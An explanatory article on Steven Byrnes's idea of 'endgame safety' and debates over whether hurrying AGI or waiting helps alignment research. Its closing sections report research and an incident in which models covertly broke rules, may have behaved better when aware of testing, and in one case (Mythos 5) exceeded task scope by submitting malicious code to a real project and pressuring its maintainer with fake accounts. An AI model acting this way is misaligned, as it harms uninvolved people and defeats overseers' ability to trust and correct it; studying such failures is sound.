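# Steven Byrnes on endgame safety: which AGI safety work can wait until AGI exists

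## What is endgame safety, and which work belongs to it?

Endgame safety is the AI safety research that people do shortly before, or even after, someone starts running AI systems powerful enough to escape human control for good. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed the term on 24 January 2023 in a short post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Some of this work has to come late because it concerns systems that do not exist yet, but some comes late only because nobody did it earlier. How much safety research can sensibly wait until then affects what people should study or fund today.

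Byrnes, a physicist by training, works on AI safety in Boston as a research fellow at Astera. He focuses on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical kind of AI that would learn in ways similar to the human brain. He claims no originality for the post, *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, and says he shared it because a couple of people had found the terminology useful. The post contains a definition and an argument about timing, but no experiment.

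### The basic terms

People use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely. Byrnes uses it to mean an AI that can work out and carry out large projects on its own, as an ambitious adult can. His test case in *Foom & Doom 1*, a June 2025 essay, is an AI that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without any human intervention. He judged that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, were nowhere near that.

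Other people think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, points out that neither of them specified a definition or a test. Astra had done well on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment and infer its goal without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning state between requests. But Byrnes's definition depends on whether an AI can found and run a company for years, which is a different accomplishment from a high score on such a benchmark. In *My AGI safety research* (December 2026), he still described the human brain's learning algorithm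 as different from LLMs and more powerful.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's motives and behaviour match what its developers intend. Capabilities research increases what AI systems can do, regardless of how they use those abilities. The two overlap because an explanation of how a learning algorithm works may help people make it safe or make it more powerful. Byrnes keeps some of his own ideas private because of this overlap, and it also affects how he classifies certain kinds of safety work.

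### The definition and its edges

Byrnes defines endgame safety as whatever safety work people “couldn't or didn't do ahead of time” and that is left for the endgame. The endgame covers the very last moments before people are “playing around with powerful AGI algorithms” that could get irreversibly out of control, and possibly some time after they start.

Byrnes's plainest example of work that nobody could do ahead of time is checking an AGI's source code. For every line, a careful engineer can ask what happens if it has a bug, or if a cosmic ray flips a bit in the computer's memory. The engineer can also write unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of a program does what it should. All of this requires the code, which Byrnes does not expect anyone to have until the endgame. He imagines that many other things will turn out the same way, in particular big-picture facts about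 AGI that people will realise only while building it. That seems likely, but nobody can list such facts in advance, so nobody can tell how much of the whole problem they make up.

“Didn't” covers work that people could have done before AGI but left undone. Suppose a question about AI motives is open today, a few people could make progress on it over ten years, and nobody tries. If the question is still open when AGI arrives, it becomes part of endgame safety. The amount of work left for the end therefore depends partly on what researchers do now, and a long list of endgame tasks would not be evidence that those tasks had to wait.

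It is less clear when the endgame begins. Byrnes writes in his 2023 post that it may have begun already, since perhaps existing methods can lead to AGI without any important new insight. He does not believe this, but he thinks it is hard to be very confident either way and wants some people to plan for the possibility. In 2025 he guessed that AGI was probably 5 to 25 years away, adding that nobody really knows. A reader commenting on the 2023 post suggested that the endgame might instead start when AI systems can do half of the research work that people were doing in 2022. By that measure, it could start well before any AI meets Byrnes's definition of AGI, and researchers who agreed on what "endgame safety" means could still disagree about whether the endgame had begun.

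The line between early and late work is also blurred. Byrnes says in a footnote that he writes as if the line were sharp, though he is sure there will really be a continuum, and that he doesn't think this matters for anything in the post. He seems to be right for his own purpose, since he only has to show, against people who would leave nearly everything to the end, that a good deal of work is clearly useful early. The continuum matters more to a researcher choosing a project. For example, in *Four visions of Transformative AI success* (January 2024), Byrnes called secure simulated environments for testing AI systems probably a great idea. Engineers can design and build such an environment years before AGI exists, but they can only put an AGI in it afterwards, and by then they may have to rebuild part of it. The researcher would need to estimate how much of the early work would survive, and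 a two-way division doesn't help with that.

### Sorting the work

Some endgame safety work is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary safety research. Byrnes describes a conversation he sometimes has, in which another safety researcher asks how he thinks people will build some aspect of AGI. He declines to answer because his opinion is either wrong, and so useless, or right, in which case spreading it might substantially speed the arrival of AGI. The other researcher protests that the answer would help with safety. Byrnes thinks this person is trying to do endgame safety now. He would rather they work on something else until an AI researcher publishes the answer, or plan for each answer that might turn out to be right.

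The anecdote illustrates a general rule that a safety problem has to wait if work on it can't start without a capabilities result that nobody has made public. The set of problems that have to wait changes over time, because each new publication on AI methods may let researchers start on a safety question they previously had no way to approach.

The table below sorts the kinds of work mentioned in the post. Byrnes did not make the table himself. “Stated” in the last column means that he classifies the work that way explicitly, or nearly so. Most rows marked “inferred” are based on his reasons for thinking that researchers will be short of time in the endgame.

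| Work | When | Reason | Basis in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing AGI source code and writing unit tests for it | Endgame | The code does not exist earlier | Stated |
| Learning facts about AGI that emerge only in building it | Endgame | Nobody yet knows what to look for | Stated, as an expectation |
| Safety problems that depend on an unpublished capabilities result | Endgame, or whenever the result comes out | Researchers lack a premise they need | Stated, through the anecdote |
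| Running safety tests on early versions of AGI | Endgame | There is nothing to test yet | Inferred |
| Planning for each possible answer to an open capabilities question | Beforehand | A list of the possibilities is enough to begin | Stated |
| Conceptual research, meaning work that clears up confused basic ideas | Beforehand | It takes years, and extra people shorten it very little | Inferred |
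| Winning broad agreement on counterintuitive ideas | Beforehand | Arguments, evidence and teaching materials mature slowly | Inferred |
| Building complex supporting tools and infrastructure | Beforehand | Design, testing and debugging take calendar time | Inferred |
| Training people in AGI safety | Beforehand | Nobody can hire large numbers of competent people at short notice | Stated |
| Steering which kind of AI gets built | Beforehand | Once one route to AGI is nearly complete, rival routes can hardly catch up | Inferred |

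The case for the endgame rows of the table is stronger than the case for the early rows. No one can review code before it exists, but people could still do conceptual research during the endgame, though it would be slow at a time when Byrnes expects everyone to be in a hurry. The early rows therefore also assume that the endgame will be short and that the work will still go at something like the pace of human researchers. Someone who expects a long endgame, or one in which AI systems do most of the thinking, could accept every endgame row and still move several early rows to the endgame.

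Steering is probably the least familiar entry. Byrnes gave an example in April 2023, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*. Connectomics is the mapping of how a brain's neurons connect to each other. On Byrnes's theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other jobs and give rise to human social instincts. He wants scientists to understand the instincts first and the learning algorithms second, ideally with a very long gap between them. If the learning algorithms came first, people would be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI and might well want to give them something like compassion, but would not know how. He complains that almost all of the best neuroscientists with a knack for AI are working on the learning algorithms.

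Byrnes argues that faster connectomics would help correct this. A wiring map of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has already learned and gives only indirect information about how it learns, whereas a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would reveal hundreds of specialised circuits. The example shows why steering has a deadline, since nobody can change the order of two discoveries after both have happened. It is less convincing as an argument for speeding up connectomics in particular. A software engineer at a Princeton connectomics laboratory replied that expecting a complete map of a mouse brain in roughly a decade would be somewhat optimistic, and that maps of whole primate brains might take a few decades. If AGI arrives in the earlier part of Byrnes's own range, the maps may come too late to affect the order.

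### What was open to researchers in 2023

Byrnes claimed in the post that there were plenty of open problems on which people could make progress immediately. He pointed to his own list of seven projects and to a set of 200 projects in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. He also named ELK, short for "eliciting latent knowledge", which is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer. Finally, he included everything on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. The post describes the field as of January 2023, so a reader looking for a project now would need a newer list.

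Byrnes described the problems as ones that "seem robustly useful", but his other views give some reason to doubt this for some of them. He expects AGI to come from a different kind of algorithm than the one in LLMs. Three months later, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he wrote that a lot of the current discussion of alignment was specific to LLMs, and that it was far from obvious to him that it would remain central for a broader range of systems. (In June 2026 he added a note that he basically stood by that post, apart from the word "plateau".) Similarly, interpretability methods developed on today's networks may carry over to a brain-like AGI, or someone may have to redo them in a hurry. Readers who share Byrnes's picture of AGI should probably trust some of the 2023 list less than he did, though this reason doesn't apply to those who expect LLMs to grow into AGI. His argument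 holds in both cases, since it only requires that some of the early work be worth doing.

### Planning for both

Byrnes calls endgame safety important and unavoidable. He says he is no “denialist” about it and doubts that anyone is. He thinks it is obvious that people can and should do some safety work now, that other safety work has to happen in the endgame, and that the field should plan for both.

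Byrnes objects to two inferences from the importance of endgame safety. One is that people should bring the endgame about as soon as possible so that they can start work on endgame safety. The other is that the field should shift resources from present research to researchers in the endgame, because they will know more about how AGI works.

In later posts, Byrnes uses the reasoning behind endgame safety more than the term itself. Several link to the 2023 post to support the point that time before AGI is valuable. In the essay on connectomics, his main reason for hoping that scientists will be slow to understand the cortex is that later AGI would leave more time for alignment research. In the essay on LLMs, he writes that the world is extremely unready for transformative AI (AI that would radically change the world) and that preparation is progressing slowly but steadily, so he would much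 rather it came later than sooner. He thinks people should be working frantically on alignment now, even if transformative AI were known to be many decades away.

By January 2024, Byrnes was applying the same reasoning to a newer proposal to leave the problem of fully autonomous AI to future people with AI assistants or enhanced brains. He didn't object to trying this, but he wanted others to work on the problem directly in the meantime, because those future people might be only slightly more competent than present researchers, would have less time, and might not appear soon enough to help.

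## Would reaching the endgame sooner help safety research?

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes argues that people don't need to hurry towards the endgame to start endgame safety work, because the endgame will come sooner or later and researchers can do that work then. He calls the opposing view "Bad argument 1". Bringing the endgame forward by N years would in effect put every alignment and strategy researcher into hibernation for N years. They would lose whatever they could have done in that time and gain nothing, since they could still do the endgame work afterwards.

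The reply assumes the endgame would be equally long in both cases. If an earlier endgame also lasted longer, the extra time would make up for at least some of the years researchers lost before it. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether it would last longer, and whether the extra time would be enough.

### Sotala's case for hurrying

Byrnes seems to have first made the hibernation comparison in 2022, in reply to Kaj Sotala, who had previously worked on AI strategy. In *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*, Sotala (2022) argued that alignment researchers need to understand how AGI works, and that more capabilities research would give them a chance to find out. He expected this research to go more slowly now than later, when computers would be faster and the brain better understood. If people put it off, progress might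 come in a sudden spurt, leaving no time to turn the new knowledge into alignment research.

Sotala said he had given up strategy research because so much depended on what AGI would look like, and one false assumption could make a whole paper meaningless. He also pointed to Redwood Research, an alignment organisation that was studying language models in the hope that the results would apply to later systems. Nobody could have done that before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced such models. If the deep learning era had started later and been shorter, an organisation like Redwood would have had less time for this work.

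His other examples concerned deception. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model, would produce confident nonsense when asked about topics it had no information on. This gave researchers a concrete case of something like deception to study, and even developers who only wanted accurate answers had a reason to fix it. Sotala also suspected that an AI would need some ability to model what people want before it could genuinely want to help them. If so, part of alignment would have to wait for a capability that AI systems then lacked.

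These examples support the claim that some alignment research depends on earlier capabilities results. They are weaker evidence that getting the results sooner gives researchers longer to use them before AGI arrives. One commenter doubted that most capabilities research produces the right kind of knowledge. He compared it to testing a new engine and learning only that it runs better or worse than expected, when engineers need sensors inside it. Sotala answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine that doesn't exist yet. Another commenter thought the case for more capabilities had probably been stronger in the past, since powerful language models already gave researchers plenty to work on.

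The commenter who made the hibernation comparison was evidently Byrnes, who used almost the same words in his own post the following January. But in 2022 he equated hurrying with hibernation only if more capabilities research now wouldn't make the development of AGI more gradual, and he called that question the "real crux." If it would, he thought there was at least a chance that hurrying would do more good than harm. He still would have been surprised if it did, partly because he thought the most valuable alignment work was the kind that steers which AGI gets built.

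In the 2023 post, Byrnes deals with this possibility separately, as a "more sensible cousin" of Bad argument 1. It has three steps:

- (A) Endgame safety is the main thing that people should be thinking about.
- (B) Endgame safety is likelier to succeed if the endgame comes sooner.
- (C) Therefore people should make the endgame happen as soon as possible.

Byrnes strongly disagrees with this version too. He mainly objects to (A), because he thinks endgame researchers will be worse off than present ones in several ways, including being short of calendar time. He also considers (B) fragile.

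### How much longer would the endgame have to be?

A commenter on Sotala's post made up some numbers to show what was at stake. Researchers could have ten years to work on the problem, seeing the kind of AI that will become AGI only in the last two. Or they could have six years and work with the right kind of AI throughout. (This period would probably begin before the endgame in Byrnes's sense, since researchers can study a type of AI before it becomes dangerous.)

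Suppose a year of research on the right kind of AI is worth r ordinary years. The ten-year schedule is then worth 8 + 2r ordinary years and the six-year schedule 6r. The shorter one is better when r is greater than 2, because it replaces eight ordinary years with four more years of research on the right kind of AI.

The example's assumptions favor hurrying, because AGI arrives four years earlier and researchers also get four more years with the right kind of AI. The table keeps the earlier arrival and varies how many extra years researchers get with that AI.

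| Extra years with the right kind of AI | Value of the six-year schedule | When it beats 8 + 2r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 2r | Never |
| 1 | 3 + 3r | r above 5 |
| 2 | 2 + 4r | r above 3 |
| 4 | 6r | r above 2 |

The top row is the hibernation case, in which researchers lose four ordinary years however large r is. In general, if hurrying brings AGI forward by h years and adds g years with the right kind of AI, it helps safety research when r is greater than 1 + h/g. Someone who favours hurrying therefore needs to estimate how much of that time it would add, as well as believe that late research is more productive.

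The calculation treats years of research as additive. If late work depends on ideas that take many years to develop, six very productive years may not make up for the missing early ones. A constant r also leaves out the possibility that researchers solve the easiest problems soon after getting access to the right systems.

### Does hurrying lengthen the endgame?

The main argument that reaching the endgame sooner would help concerns compute overhang, a stock of computing power already large enough for developers to scale up a new AI method at once. Another commenter on Sotala's post imagined an AGI built in 1999 or 2009 that needed a specialised supercomputer, when only one or two such machines existed. People could have experimented with it fairly safely while they built more. If the same AGI arrived in 2029, it might run on dozens or even billions of existing machines. He thought the early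 arrival would help only if scaling up took years or decades, and that the world would end sooner if it took months.

On this argument, people should find the algorithms for AGI while computing power is still scarce, because takeoff, the passage from the first AGI-like systems to AI far beyond human ability, would then be slower. Byrnes thinks it is too late for that because the world already has a massive compute overhang, meaning that existing hardware will be enough once someone works out how to make AGI. In a 2022 comment, he wrote that this would take "quite modest amounts of money and chips". He expected other bottlenecks to make little difference. For instance, the need for better software for programming AI chips might delay AGI by a few months if someone discovered the algorithms now, and by a few weeks if they did so a decade later. By the formula above, a gain of months would hardly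 justify bringing AGI forward by years.

Byrnes acknowledges that his claim about compute is controversial. It also depends on his expectation that AGI will come from a new and more powerful kind of algorithm. Someone who expects AGI to come from larger versions of today's LLMs has more reason to think computing power will remain a constraint, and so to worry about letting it accumulate.

His other objection, which doesn't depend on his view of AGI, is that (B) requires people to guess which bottlenecks will hold up progress, and in what order, for safety as well as capabilities. Sotala thought a better understanding of the brain would make later progress dangerously sudden. Byrnes replies that Sotala could equally well have wanted more neuroscience immediately, to make the endgame start sooner. Finding the algorithms faster just brings AGI forward if they are the last missing ingredient,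 but it gives researchers time to study them at small scale if the last ingredient is computing power. I think Byrnes shows that (B) is uncertain, but that uncertainty also makes it hard to be confident that hurrying adds no time.

Some versions of (B) rely less on hardware. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that many people there thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon followed by a slow takeoff. He cited easier coordination as well as a smaller compute overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), which tries to state this case charitably from outside OpenAI, adds that the leading developers were few, all Western and perhaps unusually cautious, and that later competitors might be harder to coordinate with. It concedes that a late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be better still. So the case for hurrying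 depends on early arrival being correlated with slow takeoff.

A commenter objected that companies can choose whether to accelerate, but not whether takeoff is slow, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Purely as an illustration, he imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration lowers the chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is only tricky, and acceleration raises that chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% with restraint. Nearly all of the difference comes from the jump from 5% to 50%, which is the claim in dispute.

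### Faster now, slower later

Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, disputed the overhang argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), mainly because removing an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For a few years, only a small circle of people knew about the technique. Once it became public, developers trained models to use it, which made them considerably more capable. Conjecture concluded that the delay before the technique became public had slowed progress, and that even a small advance now could bring catastrophe much closer because progress compounds.

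A commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, disputed the point about compounding. Suppose capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC, and a discovery multiplies C by m today. The world then reaches every later level of capability (ln m)/k years earlier. This is how long the field would have needed to make the same gain without the discovery, and the head start doesn't grow. The argument is correct for exponential growth, but another commenter suggested that a different growth curve might give a different answer.

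Another reply, apparently from alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was that a head start tends to shrink. Making AI look a year more advanced might bring AGI forward by only half a year, because investment, computing power and the number of trained people also take time to grow. Researchers would lose a year now and get half a year back later, so they would break even if later years were twice as valuable. With h and g both equal to half a year, the formula above again gives a threshold of r = 2.

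Christiano thought that time for safety research was much more valuable close to a catastrophe than earlier, and that most of the safety community's current work was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to that point. He still thought that faster AI progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He argued that the greater value of later work made progress less harmful than it looked, and said he might later decide that progress had still been beneficial in 2023.

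Unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies offers a little evidence on whether early progress slows later progress. A researcher from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of AI, reported that a large advance did not seem to affect the proportional rate of progress afterwards. This counts somewhat against Christiano's view, but the researcher called the work very preliminary, with limited data and no rigorous statistics.

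### Secrecy, and the dispute over fairness

Byrnes's critics also objected to how he framed the debate. One of them, apparently Shah, downvoted the 2023 post for misrepresenting the people it opposed. He pointed out that Sotala had argued for a longer period of effective alignment research, which is clearly different from hibernation. He didn't know of anyone who seriously believed Bad argument 1, and predicted that the post would mainly make people who already agreed with Byrnes think their opponents were stupid.

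Byrnes insisted that some people did make the bad argument, though he had trouble finding examples. He moved the stronger version from a footnote into the main text and expanded it, and Shah withdrew the downvote. Byrnes also said he regretted writing in a snarkier style than usual. I think Shah was right on the main point, because refuting the crude argument does not refute the case for a longer endgame, which Sotala had made.

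The only example Byrnes named was a comment under his own post, apparently by a user called Lone Pine. It concerned infohazards, true information that does harm if it spreads, in this case by speeding the arrival of AGI. The commenter wrote that many researchers think nobody can solve an engineering problem without discussing it freely. The commenter argued that the dangerous secrets will be out in the endgame anyway, so researchers might make more progress by working as if it had already begun.

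Byrnes answered with a hypothetical "Secret Knowledge X", which is correct, would let the commenter work out a useful alignment idea, and is also a key ingredient of AGI. As in his conversations with other safety researchers, Byrnes would keep quiet about X and let the commenter work on something else until somebody publishes it. If a company such as DeepMind discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can develop the alignment idea, and the company can go more slowly because its competitors lack X.

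This answer is persuasive if X is what's holding AGI up. If AGI also needs some other discovery that will take longer, publishing X now might not speed it up at all, and would give alignment researchers more time with X. So Byrnes also has to guess the order of the bottlenecks. Keeping X secret has the advantage that he can still publish it later if he turns out to be wrong, while nobody can take back a publication. But X may then come out so late that researchers have little time to use it.

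### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since given a more formal argument for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he models when to launch superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) if waiting makes the launch safer but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching immediately then gives them a longer life expectancy than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

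The part most relevant to endgame safety is a model in which the rate of safety progress changes once AGI exists. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can finally study the real system and use its abilities to help them. The gains then shrink as they solve the easier problems. He uses these rates in his scenarios:

| Period | Length | Proportional fall in risk per year |
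|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Just after AGI becomes available | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Next period | 1 year | 25% |
| Following period | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| After that | Unlimited | 2% |

On these numbers, the remaining risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years after AGI becomes available. Before AGI, the same reduction would take more than 12 years at 5% a year, or about 6 years at 10%. So r averages roughly 10 over those 1.3 years if the earlier rate is 5%, or roughly 5 if it is 10%, and afterwards it falls to about 1 or lower. Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate a pattern and did not measure them.

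If the arrival date of AGI is fixed, a short pause before deployment is usually best in his model. If the risk would be 50% today, the best pause ranges from under four months to about four years across his eight scenarios. If the decision-maker can also speed up AGI, doing so is often best. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This doesn't support (B), because hurrying doesn't make the launch safer in the model. The windfall is the same size whenever AGI arrives, so hurrying only removes the safety progress that would have come before AGI. In one scenario, risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year during the ten years to AGI. With a pause of 1.3 years after AGI arrives, the rates imply a risk of about 16% at launch. If the decision-maker can skip the ten years, the best choice in the model is to do so and launch after the same pause, at a risk of about 26%. The benefits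 outweigh the extra danger because fewer people die while waiting and the survivors start their better lives sooner. Byrnes's hibernation reply therefore holds in Bostrom's model as far as safety research is concerned, and the reasons to hurry are unrelated to that research.

The model also lets the decision-maker choose how long to pause. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, but that current leads are a few months. If competition rules out a longer pause, much of the windfall may never arrive, and giving up years of earlier research to reach it would be a mistake.

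Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the model leaves out future generations and mostly measures well-being, when many people also have preferences about what happens to humanity. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

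Critics made similar points in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a remote chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but thought its implications were worth working out. He also wrote that if people were safe both individually and collectively, the same outlook would favour a much slower pace. In earlier work that counted future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. Someone who gives those generations much weight would probably prefer the 16% launch to the 26% one, despite the ten-year wait.

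## Will researchers do better work once AGI-like systems exist?

Researchers in the endgame will know more than anyone does now about how AGI works, and they will probably have test results from early versions of it. Some people conclude that the field should spend less on research now and save its resources for the endgame, when those resources will achieve more. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes calls this "Bad argument 2". The argument doesn't involve changing when AGI arrives, so his point about hibernating researchers doesn't refute it.

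The argument has considerable merit. A wrong guess about AGI can make early work useless, as Sotala found in strategy research, and a funder who waits can avoid paying for wrong guesses. Byrnes agrees that endgame researchers will be better placed in some ways, but he thinks they will be much worse off in others, mostly because they will need things that money can't buy at short notice.

### Shortages in the endgame

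Byrnes expects competition to put endgame researchers under severe time pressure, because if they don't deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. He also expects delay to be harder to arrange than it is now, because many powerful actors around the world will probably think by then that a sprint to AGI could succeed. This political forecast could turn out wrong if visible danger makes governments more willing to hold companies back.

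A larger budget would only partly make up for the lost time. Hiring a hundred times as many people rarely gets a job done a hundred times as fast, and an organisation that hires quickly soon has to take people who know less or need long training. This weakens Bad argument 2, in which present and future research compete for the same money, because the people who learn the subject now are the ones future funders will want to hire. Some early spending would therefore be worthwhile even if none of the early results remained useful. Supporting tools and infrastructure also take time to build, whatever the budget.

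Persuading people may take even longer. Byrnes notes that evolution and plate tectonics seem to have become accepted partly because stubborn opponents died. His example from AI is Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Numenta, who read a book on AI risk and thought its arguments were stupid. When a commenter said Byrnes was the dismissive one, Byrnes pointed to his long published replies to Hawkins. Their disagreement has lasted, but it would have lasted just as long if Hawkins were right.

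Byrnes also argues that early findings can influence which kind of AGI people build, as in his hopes for neuroscience. This is a strong reason to start early, but it depends on the kind of guess that supporters of Bad argument 2 distrust. Anyone who promotes a supposedly safer design in 2026 has to judge its safety without having seen it work.

### Soares's model of serial time

Byrnes thinks conceptual research is especially likely to need years of calendar time, and he refers readers to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for theoretical work on alignment. Soares gave a toy model in 2022. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years fall into four chunks, each of which takes 25 consecutive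 years, however many people help.

The four long chunks can run side by side, so the whole project takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years off, researchers have one year to spare. Suppose someone speeds up AGI by two years and in exchange completes all 900 years of parallel work. The project then fails because the long chunks still need 25 years and only 24 remain.

Soares chose the numbers to illustrate the point and said his real picture was more complicated. The result also depends on AGI arriving close to the deadline. If AGI were 40 years off, losing two years would do no damage, and if it were 20 years off, the project would fail even without losing them. Since nobody knows the date, losing a year lowers the odds of finishing in time. For example, suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 5 and 25 years from now, the range Byrnes guessed in 2025, and the longest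 chunk takes 10 years instead of 25. Researchers then have a 75% chance of finishing in time. That chance falls to 65% if AGI comes two years earlier than it otherwise would have, or if researchers start the longest chunk two years late.

The model also gives some support to Bad argument 2. Four people, each working alone for 25 years, could do all of the long chunks. The remaining 90% of the labour could wait until the last five years. A funder who took the numbers literally would pay for a small amount of slow work immediately and save most of the money. But researchers would need to have those last five years, and Soares expected only a handful of years, at best, after the first primitive AGI. He also thought it more realistic to get the 900 person-years from 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. A field of that size would need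 to start recruiting well before the endgame.

Soares put studies of how existing AI systems behave at the parallel end of the range, because many people can make observations at once. He put work that needs a theory of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them, at the serial end. He argued that technical fields often start from slightly wrong ideas and keep them until a new generation has enough training to understand the problem and is young enough to see it differently. He doubted that any amount of talent and money could fit three rounds of this into five years, if alignment needed that many, and he thought even 25 years would be fast.

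One commenter objected that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering can speed up greatly, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. On that view, large amounts of parallel work become useful only after the serial work has succeeded.

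### Concepts without systems

Other critics doubted that the slow conceptual work could succeed early. In a late 2022 discussion of Soares's views, one commenter said that fairly little current alignment work felt serial to him. Much of the conceptual work seemed confused to him, and he thought it needed systems that showed agency, planning and awareness of their own situation. Without them, he thought, it was extremely hard to tell real progress from convincing falsehoods. If he was right, 25 years of early theory might produce an elaborate theory that was wrong, and the real serial work would begin only when suitable systems arrived.

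The person who answered him accepted that existing work was poor, but said this didn't show what kind of work the problem required. He said researchers could test ideas on small neural networks that they already understood completely. He also pointed to work on learned optimisation, which concerns whether a trained system might pursue goals that differ from the ones its developers trained it on. The critic agreed that this was a plausible example of serial work that hadn't needed more advanced AI. They agreed that some useful theory can come early but disagreed about how much.

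Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. She said they did theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments in reinforcement learning (training by reward). She thought the theory had achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and she noted that MIRI had admitted its own efforts had failed. In her view, good alignment research depends on trying things and correcting what goes wrong.

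Her history is strong evidence against leaving theorists to work for years without tests, but weaker evidence against early research in general. She largely credits reinforcement learning from human feedback with making language models helpful. In this method, people compare a system's outputs, and developers train it towards the ones those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had developed its modern form by 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots. These were toy experiments of the kind she describes, and the method was ready when language models became good enough to need it.

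A commenter who strongly supported Byrnes's post conceded part of the critics' case. If machine learning had frozen at its 2007 level for 50 years, the commenter wrote, alignment research would at some point have stalled for lack of new capabilities. But the commenter thought researchers in 2023 were very far from exhausting what they could learn from existing systems. This is probably the best way to reconcile the two sides. Conceptual work needs systems to test it against, but not necessarily the final ones, and the case for waiting becomes strong only when researchers can no longer learn much from the systems they have.

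### Failures that researchers can see

Byrnes's remaining reason is that having an early AGI to study, the main attraction of waiting, may not be enough to make it safe. An endgame researcher might have the code of an early AGI that reliably deceives people and still not know how to stop the deception. An apparent fix may only hide the problem and make it worse, for instance by making the system better at not getting caught. Or the researcher may find that the whole approach is wrong, with no time left to start again. Recent work on language models provides some evidence about hidden faults, although these systems are not AGI in Byrnes's sense.

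In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. They taught the models a set of principles against scheming and trained them to reason about these before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The study therefore shows how a fix could look better than it is, though not that the training made the models more deceptive elsewhere.

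A year later, researchers could examine a serious failure from an actual incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack did no real-world harm.

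The model's reasoning during the incident had described its targets as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. They replayed the run from just before the malicious submission, giving the model a summary of its earlier work and up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let it continue, with another program imitating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

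After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 samples. Five of the other six models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. That result depended partly on the question's wording. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions.

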